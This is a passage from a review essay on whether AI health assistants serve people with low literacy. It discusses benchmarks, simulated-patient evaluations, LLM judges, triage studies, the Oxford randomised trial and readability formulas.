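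Gourabathina and colleagues do not claim that a given change will reliably make advice worse. Overall accuracy on these messages stayed about the same even though more patients were wrongly kept at home, so other errors presumably became rarer. In a separate test with more than 1,300 clinical cases, they had models diagnose the condition from either a written case or a simulated conversation. Typos lowered accuracy by about seven points, as did changing the patient's gender in cases where it was irrelevant. The models seem to have been generally fragile, and no more sensitive to signs of low literacy than to other changes. That is still a problem for a patient like Carol, because her messages would always contain signs of low literacy.

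### What newer models do with the same question

The same kind of test on more recent models finds smaller effects. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied requests for help with writing, such as drafting an email. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, and sent 5,000 versions to each of 34 models that anyone can download. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. When a request was one point better on a four-point scale for features such as spelling or development of ideas, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 higher. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21.

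The models seldom copied spelling or grammatical mistakes into their answers, but they reproduced weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help because they write poorly may therefore get a correctly spelled email that is still badly organised.

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the method to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on health questions. It started with 60 low-risk questions, on topics such as vaccines and allergies, and varied their language (English or Chinese), register (formal or colloquial) and signs of health literacy (high or low). The high-literacy versions used medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy versions were less technical and less organised.

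Refusals had almost disappeared, and the models answered all the medical questions with hardly any unnecessary disclaimers. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But low-literacy wording led the models to omit more key information and give fewer concrete next steps. On a five-point scale of how much substance an answer had lost, the average difference was 0.12 points, in the same direction for all five models. Colloquial language alone did not change this score.

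A gap of 0.12 is small compared with the differences between models. The weakest, Llama 3.3, scored 0.79 points worse than the best, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a person with little medical vocabulary would usually get a fuller answer from DeepSeek than a well-informed person would get from Llama. For users with low digital and health literacy, the choice of assistant may matter more than how they phrase the question.

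On this evidence, the gap has narrowed a good deal since 2024 but has not closed. Xu and colleagues found a slight loss of detail, where Poole-Dayan and colleagues had found refusals and wrong answers. But the two tests are not equivalent. Xu and colleagues never told the models about the user's schooling or nationality, which together had the largest effect on Claude 3 Opus. They also excluded emergencies, so they would not have used a question like Carol's, where one missing warning could matter far more than you would expect from an average of 0.12.

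Models that refuse no one can still treat users differently. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for career advice on behalf of users of different ages, genders and nationalities. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more with younger men. The study did not vary users' education.

### Simpler wording or less information

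Part of the difference Xu and colleagues measured may be reasonable. Their high-literacy versions of the questions contained clearer context as well as medical terms, and a more precise question tends to get a more detailed answer. The researchers also counted an explanation of the underlying biology as part of a complete answer. Some of the original questions ask for this directly, such as one about how the HPV vaccine produces immunity, but someone who asks in everyday words whether they are too old for the vaccine may not want that explanation. Leaving out next steps is harder to justify, since a person with low health literacy is less likely to work them out alone.

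Readability scores cannot separate helpful simplification from lost information. The commonly used Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The readability formula depends only on the length of sentences and words, so deleting a long sentence about when to seek urgent care will usually improve an answer's score. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) applied this formula and four similar ones to explanations of medical diagnoses. The explanations became simpler for less educated users, and Claude's fell to about grade 6.8 for those with a high school education or less. Overall, the explanations still tended to be harder to read than public health guidance recommends. An answer can therefore omit information that a less educated reader needs and still be too difficult for them.

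Xu and colleagues tried to correct the loss of information by instructing the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the wording. Averaged over all versions of the questions, the measure of lost substance improved by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but DeepSeek's answers became slightly less informative. A health service that wanted to rely on such an instruction would have to test it on the model it uses.

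## How evaluations represent users with low literacy

Published tests of health assistants mostly represent users who can describe a problem clearly. Experts write many of the questions, language models and clinicians rate the answers, and studies with people often recruit from online panels. Some recent tests include users with low literacy, but a language model usually simulates them.

### Who writes the questions

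A doctor would ask Carol about her leg before recommending a painkiller. Medical test questions usually skip this step because the question writer has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague complaint and a description that a clinician could use. The paper cites reviews to argue that much of the evidence on medical LLMs comes from exam-style tasks, experts' questions and cases written by clinicians, while fewer studies use patients' own words.

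The missing stage matters a great deal in medicine. In a 1975 study cited by Hua and colleagues, doctors working from the referral letter and the patient's own account made a diagnosis that matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A model could do very well on cases that doctors have written up and still handle a user's first message badly. An Oxford trial has since found that neither benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do with an assistant.

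Hua and colleagues wrote four cases to test first contact directly, each opening with a short, mostly harmless-sounding message. One, which is very close to Carol's, begins "leg sore maybe pulled it". The patient turns out to have one swollen calf after a long ride and to use hormonal contraception. In July 2026 they sent the cases, without operator instructions, to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

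In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the sore leg, all three models gave advice for a strained muscle, including painkillers, before asking about the risk of a clot. Eight of the 12 first replies included at least three questions relevant to urgency, but a reader who stops at the painkillers won't reach questions at the end. The models did better with "chest hurt", which was alarming enough that all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions.

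Hua and colleagues then added an instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. With this instruction, none of the 12 runs still gave early home-care advice, but the models did not always ask the right questions. In a case that opened with vomiting and possible food poisoning, only one of three models asked in its first reply about long-term illness or regular medicines, which would have revealed the patient's insulin-treated diabetes.

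The four cases were picked to illustrate the problem and run once per model and condition, so they cannot show how often it happens. The misspellings are also a doctor's idea of how a patient types. But the leg case makes it likely that Carol would get roughly the reply she least fears and least needs, from models released well after those that refused Alexei's questions.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

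In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of this figure came from how the question was asked.

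The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers, and those 64 answers cover only four written cases. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender. The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency by letter, rely only on the information in the message and ask no questions. The cases are in the first person, but few patients write like that. The cases give exact durations and the number of inhaler puffs, and half include measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results.

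Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two studies, with opposite results. In the first, they used language models to write 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models chose the right level of urgency 6.4 percentage points more often when the message was in a patient's style and they could answer freely (70.1%, against 63.6% under exam conditions). On the asthma scenario, three of the five models were right in at most 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, but in every run when they could use their own words. Both Claude models were right in every run in either format.

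In the second study, which tested six models on the 60 original cases, free answers to patient-style messages did slightly worse than answers to the original prompt. The table also gives the results for the four emergency cases.

| Message and form of answer | Right level of urgency, 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
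| Patient-style wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The models did best when they read a natural message and answered with a letter. Keeping the original wording and removing only the exam rules made little difference (80.6%). So the 6.4-point gain doesn't show that natural messages generally improve triage. It came from different, and possibly easier, scenarios and did not appear in the cases that started the debate.

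The 50% in the table also needs careful interpretation. All of those under-triaged answers told the patient to get care the same day, which two other language models scored as one level too low. Many free answers also made the advice conditional, telling the patient to go to an emergency department if some further sign was present. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reasonably point out that conversations work this way, and that a single-message test cannot account for it. But conditional advice is harder to follow. Someone who has trouble finding one fact in a short text has to find the condition, work out whether it applies and then act on it, possibly while short of breath.

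Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. In the data that Ramaswamy and colleagues released, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in their standard versions. That result makes 51.6% look much less like a stable error rate, though one in four is still concerning and four cases are too few to settle the question.

Neither side tested poorly worded messages from real people. The patient-style rewrites were not allowed to add or remove any fact, and each ended by asking whether the patient should be seen and how soon. A physician checked them all and had eight replaced, some because they had softened the urgency. Carol's message would have failed that check because it contains hardly any of the facts. The closest thing to evidence on her situation comes from a different part of the original study. Hua and colleagues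 report that when friends or relatives played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. Patients who don't recognise a warning sign may play it down in the same way.

### Who rates the answers

Language models now do much of the rating in published tests, and they usually judge an answer without knowing who asked, which is called context-blind evaluation. This works well enough when an answer is equally safe for everyone, but health advice often isn't. "Check your blood pressure at home and ring your GP if it stays high" is good advice for a retired nurse with a monitor, but much less safe for a man who has no monitor, isn't registered with a GP and doesn't know what the two numbers mean.

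In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) used about 2,700 Reddit posts to produce questions on health and personal finance that anyone might ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals with postgraduate degrees and experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation, chronic illness and low technical literacy.

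Another OpenAI model, o3, rated every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated the same answers twice, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile provided.

The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when rated for a generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated for highly vulnerable clients. This drop occurred for all three assistants, on both health and financial questions. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point on health questions and did not fall on financial ones. For clients of low vulnerability, the generic score was about right or slightly too low, so scores that ignore the user's context are most accurate for the people least likely to be harmed.

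Users might close this gap by saying more about themselves. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new answers. With more details, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score given by a judge without the profile.

It made no significant difference whether the details were the ones professionals thought most relevant or the ones users said they would be most likely to mention. On health questions, the two groups' top five overlapped almost completely. But these users regularly used LLMs and ranked 14 kinds of information from a list the researchers gave them, whereas Carol had no list to remind her of the flight.

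The size of the drop is uncertain because nobody compared o3's ratings with those of human experts. A model told that a user is poor, ill and alone may mark down almost any advice, even what a good doctor would say. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on their prompt, scale and choice of judge, and put more weight on the direction, which was the same in all six combinations of assistant and subject. Low technical literacy was also only one of the factors that made up vulnerability, so the two-point drop does not isolate the effect of literacy.

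Human experts would not entirely solve the problem, because they read better than users with low literacy. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked two emergency physicians to rate simulated conversations in which an assistant explained a patient's hospital discharge instructions. One physician gave 42 of 45 conversations full marks for clarity. The two physicians' clarity rankings barely agreed on the conversations both had rated. Doctors can judge whether an explanation is correct, but people who struggle with text are better judges of whether it is clear, and none of them took part in the study.

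### A simulated patient with limited literacy

Some researchers now use one language model to play the patient and another to play the assistant. This is cheap, avoids participant fatigue, and lets researchers vary the patient's literacy while keeping the illness the same.

In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) used this method on a chat-based decision aid that recommends antidepressants. They built 60 medical profiles from American health records and gave them different ways of talking. The patient with limited health literacy speaks in short, hesitant fragments and calls a medicine "my morning pill", the one for "my nerves", while the proficient patient says "fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily". The replies averaged about grade 3.6 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula for limited literacy and 11.9 for proficient.

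The decision aid translates what the patient says into standard medical terms. It searches a list for likely matches, picks one, and passes only that one to the part of the program that chooses a drug. It picked the correct term 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient literacy, 69.6% for those with functional literacy and 47.6% for those with limited literacy. Its drug recommendations were also less accurate for patients with limited literacy. Their F1 score, which reflects both wrong and missed recommendations and has a maximum of 1, was 0.48, compared with 0.73 for proficient patients. Since it takes six to twelve weeks to tell whether an antidepressant works, a patient might not discover the mistake for months.

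A single average would conceal most of this. Suppose 15% of a clinic's patients have limited literacy and the rest are proficient. The clinic would see

0.15 × 47.6% + 0.85 × 81.9% = 76.8%

which is only about five points below the figure for proficient patients. The average can even improve while the gap grows. If an update raised accuracy by two points for proficient patients and lowered it by ten for limited ones, the overall figure would rise from 76.8% to 77.0%. A developer watching only that number would release the update.

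It is uncertain how far the gap would hold with real patients. Shawon and colleagues had a nurse and a psychology graduate check samples of the conversations, and a model judge rated 98.4% of the medical facts from limited-literacy patients as accurately expressed. But the checkers accepted colloquial stand-ins, such as "happy pills" for Prozac, which could mean any of a dozen drugs. Some of the failures may therefore involve details that no person or software could have recovered from the patient's words. A pharmacist who heard "my morning pill" would ask to see the box, and Shawon and colleagues likewise suggest that the aid should ask for clarification.

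The way these simulated users talk is also something of a stereotype. Many people with low health literacy know the name of a pill they have taken daily for years, or can copy it from the packet, but may not know that it interacts with something else they take. A simulation that represents low literacy mainly through vocabulary will mainly reveal problems with vocabulary. Nobody has yet compared these conversations with those of real patients, although Shawon and colleagues plan a trial.

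### Benchmarks that vary the user

Few benchmarks report a result for literacy. *MIRA*, by Xu and colleagues, reports that low-literacy wording led to slightly less detailed answers. Two other benchmarks from 2026 vary the user in a conversation, which should be a harder test.

DischargeBench has 320 simulated patients based on real hospital records, half of them with low health literacy. The instructions for the low-literacy patients describe people who can't reliably interpret prescription labels, misread dosing intervals, and nod along to hide their confusion. Patients also vary in education, personality and how reliably they remember their medical history. The assistant has to explain the diagnosis, the medicines, the follow-up and the signs that mean the patient should return to hospital.

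GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eight models for covering the required topics, at 0.70 out of 1. It also scored highest, at 0.72, when the simulated patients answered six questions about what they had learned. For every model, comprehension was lowest with distrustful patients and next lowest with anxious ones. In their main results, Jang and colleagues break comprehension down by personality and diagnosis but not by health literacy, although they balanced the patients for it. They do report simulation failures by health literacy, and these were slightly less common with low-literacy patients (5.6%) than with high-literacy ones (8.2%).

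A literacy comparison probably wouldn't have meant much. The simulated patients could see the whole conversation when they answered the six questions, so they didn't have to remember anything. They also don't seem to have struggled with difficult text. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at about grade 10.6, while Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote within the recommended range of grades 6 to 8. The two covered almost the same share of the topics, yet the patients understood more from GPT-5.4-mini (0.67, against 0.55). Other differences between the models could explain this, but if half of these patients had really struggled with written instructions, the plainer text would probably have had some advantage.

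Jang and colleagues also excluded anyone over 65 and anyone with a recorded psychiatric or cognitive condition, and assumed that every patient spoke fluent English. They present the benchmark as a screening step before tests with people, which seems like the right use for it.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered six subjects and 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For health, each of 200 medical cases was given to five different simulated patients and a neutral, cooperative one. The facts of the illness stayed the same, but the patients varied in familiarity with medical language, trust, privacy, patience and readiness to volunteer information. The assistant played the doctor, and its main score was the share of necessary inquiries on a checklist that it covered. The table gives averages over the 20 models, out of 100.

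| Simulated patient | Inquiries covered | Patient facts obtained | Expressed requests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, trusting, forthcoming | 58.1 | 67.6 | 95.0 |
| Informed, sceptical, forthcoming | 57.9 | 67.9 | 95.2 |
| Neutral | 55.9 | 63.7 | not scored |
| Novice, trusting, patient | 51.9 | 52.8 | 94.1 |
| Novice, trusting, private, hurried | 51.0 | 51.7 | 81.1 |
| Novice, sceptical, private, hurried | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.5 |

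All three novices got less thorough consultations than the neutral patient, so a benchmark that used only the neutral patient would overstate how well the models serve them.

Deng and colleagues caution that each patient combines several traits. But the trusting, patient novice differs from the trusting, informed patient only in familiarity with medical language and readiness to volunteer information, two of the five traits. With the novice, the models covered 6.2 points less of the checklist and learned 14.7 points fewer of the facts, so privacy and impatience are not needed to produce the gap. It is unknown which of the two traits matters more, though a patient who volunteers little will reveal less.

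The models met 94% of that same novice's expressed requests, almost the same share as for the informed patients. They explained terms when asked and were responsive throughout, but they obtained much less information about the illness. A real patient could be quite satisfied with such a conversation.

The gap also varied widely between models. GPT-6 Sol covered 47.7% of the checklist with the trusting, informed patient and 36.8% with the trusting, patient novice, while MiniMax M3 covered 62.7% and 62.2%. So at least one model could largely make up for a patient who says little, though it was far from the strongest model on the benchmark's other subjects.

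### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

A language model playing a novice user still has all its own knowledge. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested whether that knowledge shows in what the model writes as the user. Huang took real chatbot conversations in which the user had stated an opinion and the assistant had either endorsed or challenged it, had a language model write the user's next message, and compared it with the real user's message.

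Real and simulated users differed most clearly when the assistant endorsed a wrong belief. Real users who replied disputed the endorsement 12% of the time, while the main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, disputed it 58% of the time. In one conversation, a user believed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the reasoning. The real user restated the argument, but the simulator, playing the same user, explained what was wrong with it.

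This is a serious fault in a simulated user with low health literacy, because the real people it represents are at risk when an assistant confirms a mistake and they don't notice. GPT-6 Luna also played most of the users in PersonaChatBench, so the novices in that benchmark may have been better at catching errors than real novices. However, the benchmark's health score depends more on what patients reveal than on what they dispute.

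When Huang told Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown, disputes over wrongly endorsed beliefs fell from 57% to 41% in the conversations used for this test, still far above the human rate. Among the other simulators, Claude Haiku 4.5 was indistinguishable from real users in how strongly it reacted to being challenged, though Huang tested it on only 200 conversations. Language models also judged which beliefs were wrong, and two of them agreed only moderately. Because the gap is so wide (58% to 12%), this disagreement probably affects the gap's measured size more than whether it exists.

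Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative, according to several 2026 studies that Huang cites. This is compatible with the finding that Luna argued more than people did, because the two concern different behaviour. The simulators write longer messages than real users and are less likely to leave, and some disclose information too early. A real person who is confused by the second reply may close the window, and the test would need to count that as a failure.

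The usual checks on simulators miss many such faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as revealing every requirement at the start or approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks caught six, five and six of the ten. Users that approved broken work even got higher combined scores than users without faults. The tasks were things like building web apps, so the figures don't carry over to medicine, but DischargeBench was checked in a way that has the same weakness. Two emergency physicians agreed at least 91% of the time that its simulated patients talked and behaved as their descriptions required, but a simulated patient can sound confused and still understand everything.

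### Who joins studies with people

The obvious remedy is to test assistants with real people, but researchers often recruit participants from online panels. Kempermann and colleagues recruited both groups through Prolific, screening one for postgraduate degrees and the other for regular use of LLMs. This was reasonable because they wanted professional knowledge from the first group and experience of chatbots from the second. However, vulnerable people appeared in the study only as characters that highly educated people had made up.

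Panels with looser entry rules have a milder version of the same problem. The Irish survey missed the adults with the least schooling, and nearly all the older Americans surveyed through Prolific were online every day. To join a panel, a person has to hear of it, open an account, read a consent form and follow written instructions, and every study then requires more reading and following of instructions. Many researchers also discard answers from participants who fail an attention check, such as a question that tells them to tick "strongly disagree". This removes careless participants, but also some who tried and misread the question.

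Weighting only partly makes up for having too few people with low literacy in a panel. Suppose 20% of adults have limited health literacy but only 2% of a 1,000-person panel do. The researcher can count each of those 20 people ten times to give the group its proper share of the total, but the estimate for the group still comes from 20 people. If half of them followed a piece of bad advice, the true figure for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

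A larger panel would narrow that range, but it wouldn't make the 20 people any more typical. They have limited health literacy, but they can manage an online account and are willing to fill in forms for small payments. People who can't or won't do those things may use an assistant quite differently, and weighting can't recover the behaviour of people who never took part. Researchers who recruit in clinics or libraries and read the questions aloud will reach more of them, at a higher cost per person. If a relative usually types for a participant, the study should probably include that relative too.

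## Trials of whether people reach the right decision with an assistant

In a 2026 KFF poll, 41% of people who got health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (cited in *CARE-Bench*, 2026, a benchmark for advice on how urgently to seek care). Researchers can test whether an assistant helps people make such decisions by giving it to some people, leaving others to their usual sources, and counting how many in each group choose correctly.

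### The Oxford trial

The most informative trial so far is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, aiming for a sample that matched the national population.

Each participant worked through one or two of ten invented medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. Three doctors helped write the scenarios, which used ordinary language and included details of the patient's life and medical history, some of them irrelevant. The illnesses included a common cold, gallstones, bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage) and a blood clot in the lungs. Carol would risk a clot in the lungs if one in her calf went untreated.

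Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition that had influenced their choice. The choice of care was correct if it matched the level the three doctors had agreed on. Four other doctors listed conditions for each scenario, and a participant's answer was correct if it included at least one condition on the list.

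The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the NHS site. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also had the models answer from the full text of each scenario, without a participant. The table compares these answers with what the models wrote in conversation with participants.

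| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition, in conversation | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had all the facts, and in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, whichever model they had used. The rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation. The larger drop, at least another 34 points, came between the conversation and the participant's answer, after the assistant had mentioned a relevant condition.

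Participants had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

The scoring probably exaggerates this loss. It didn't penalise wrong conditions, so someone who listed every condition the model mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time, while someone who listed only one got no credit if it was wrong. But the control group was scored the same way and did better. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with assistants (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people with assistants named one, about 47% of the control group did.

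Carol doesn't need to know the name of her condition as long as she gets to a doctor in time, so her choice of care matters more. The trial found no significant difference in that choice. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were correct, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a true difference of five or six points in either direction.

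The models' own advice also limited how well participants could do. Given every fact, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who described the case perfectly and followed the assistant's advice exactly would still often have been wrong.

### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a participant with the gallstones scenario. The participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and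 the model suggested indigestion.

These participants had read a clear account of the symptoms, which doctors had checked. Carol would have to realise for herself that her swollen calf was worth mentioning, so the trial may understate how much real patients leave out. But a person in pain can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to continue the conversation than a participant paid £2.25.

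Two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. The model told the first to rest in a dark room and take a painkiller, and the second to go to an emergency room. Andrew Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences". One of those words was "suddenly", which only the second participant used. Sudden onset is a warning sign, which partly justifies the different advice. Reassuring the first participant is much harder to justify, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, as the model told the second participant.

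Other failures came from the models. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added incorrect ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and also gave the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in Britain.

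Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. But some redirected the model when it went wrong. One participant with the kidney-stone scenario steered Llama 3 away from a misreading of the symptoms and reached the correct conclusion. Doing this takes some confidence about which symptoms matter, which people with low health literacy are less likely to have.

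Standard tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated users chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results. Their accuracy was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated users were ten points more accurate at choosing care, real users were only two or three points more accurate. Simulated users' accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real users.

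### Education and literacy in the trial

In the article, Bean and colleagues report no separate results for people with less education or weaker reading, and they did not measure health literacy. Participants stated their education, English fluency, internet use, medical expertise and experience with LLMs beforehand, and supplementary tables give the results of tests for confounding by these characteristics. These tests check whether the comparison between groups was fair, but they don't show whether less educated people gain or lose more from an assistant.

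Even if the trial had tested literacy, it would have been too small to show much about people with low health literacy. If they had given a tenth of the responses, each trial arm would have had 60 responses from them, and the estimated difference in correct choices between an assistant and the usual sources would have been uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

Another 392 people started the opening questionnaire but never reached a scenario. Many were probably busy or bored, but some may have left because they struggled to read or fill in the form.

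People with low health literacy would probably have done worse with an assistant than the average participant, because they would have found it harder to decide what to report and to choose among the suggestions. They might also have done worse with a search engine and the NHS website, which require a lot of reading. So it is uncertain whether an assistant puts them at a greater or smaller disadvantage than the sources they would otherwise use.

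### Newer assistants, and a task where one helped

All three models in the trial are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the study, and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks too, but are unsure whether people will get better results with them.

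The problem may not have gone away. The newer models that Hua and colleagues tested in July 2026 still mostly gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Follow-up questions mainly help the model get information that people would otherwise leave out. They would reduce the larger loss, between the model's answer and the person's decision, only if a better-informed model also gave people fewer suggestions to choose from or made clearer which one to act on.

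A larger trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, ended in July 2025. It had 6,360 participants, nearly five times as many as the Oxford trial. According to Veeva's listing, participants first guessed the illness and the right care by themselves, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing each person's answers before and after shows directly whether the assistant corrected mistakes or introduced them. No results seem to have appeared yet.

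Assistants may be more useful for a less demanding task, such as helping people prepare for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that asks about the visit and the patient's symptoms, explains what is likely to happen, answers health questions in plain language, suggests questions for the doctor and writes a summary. The study ran in Google's health app from November 2025 to May 2026, and the analysis covered 802 American adults. The control group also had a chatbot, built on the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) but given only a brief instruction to answer health questions without giving medical advice.

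After the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the preparation assistant felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%. Three primary care doctors who knew nothing about the study's design rated 67.2% of the assistant's completed conversations as comprehensive throughout, and 50.6% of the control chatbot's. They rated both similarly high for safety.

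This is good evidence that people feel better prepared after a structured conversation than after an unstructured one. It is weaker evidence that they were better prepared, because their own ratings were not significantly correlated with the doctors' ratings. The comparison also can't show that the assistant works better than pen and paper, because everyone had a chatbot.

The task suits people with low health literacy. A written list of questions could help those who, like the embarrassed Irish patients, don't ask a clinician to explain again. A doctor also sees the patient afterwards and may catch the assistant's mistakes. Carol has no appointment, so she would lack that safeguard.

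But Tan and colleagues did not report whether the people who most need this help benefited. When they analysed what predicted a good rating, they adjusted for age and sex but not for education or literacy. All participants spoke English and used the app on an Android phone. Only 1,656 of the 5,960 people who enrolled started a conversation, and participants finished the preparation in 58% of the conversations analysed.

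### How hard the answers are to read

In the Oxford trial, many participants left out a correct suggestion shown on the screen. Some may have misjudged it, but others may not have noticed or understood it. Researchers often estimate a text's difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which is based only on sentence and word length.

Suppose an assistant writes this to Carol: "If you experience persistent swelling, warmth or redness in one leg, you should seek medical attention promptly, as these symptoms may indicate a blood clot." The sentence has 25 words and 40 syllables, so its grade is

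0.39 × 25 + 11.8 × (40 ÷ 25) − 15.59 = 13.0

which is the level of a first-year college student. A plain rewrite might be: "If one leg is swollen, warm or red, you may have a blood clot. You should see a doctor today." It has 20 words in two sentences and 23 syllables:

0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × (23 ÷ 20) − 15.59 = 1.9

The rewrite is better for Carol because it uses shorter words, puts the action in its own sentence and replaces "promptly" with "today". The formula doesn't measure the last two improvements. It can also give a good score to dangerously wrong advice. "If one leg is swollen, warm or red, you may have a small strain. You should rest at home today" scores grade 1.3, slightly easier than the correct version. The formula also counts every short word as easy, although patients may not know that "stool" can mean faeces.

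Schmidt, Lichy and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as a Support Tool for Informed Consent and Preoperative Patient Education*, measured the reading level of GPT-4's answers to 20 common questions about penile implant surgery. The average was grade 15.9, near the end of a college degree, and the grades for the four groups of questions ranged from 14.0 to 17.4. The three urologists who rated the answers gave them more than 4 out of 5 for clarity and relevance, but like the physicians in DischargeBench, they could follow text that many patients could not.

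They were much less satisfied with how complete the answers were. When asked about the risks of the operation, the model listed infection, pain and device malfunction without saying how common any of them was. The seven-word reply is easier to read than most of the others, but a patient deciding about surgery learns little from it.

GPT-4's answers date from March 2024. GPT-5.4-mini's grade of 10.6 in DischargeBench was much lower, but discharge instructions call for simpler language than answers to surgical questions do, so we can't tell from the two grades how much assistants have improved.

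More complete answers can be harder to follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' replies to questions written in the style of patients. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. Ten laypeople is a very small sample, but their average age was about 25, and all had a degree or were studying for one. If they had trouble with the most complete replies, an adult at Level 1 would probably struggle more.

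### Rewriting in plain language

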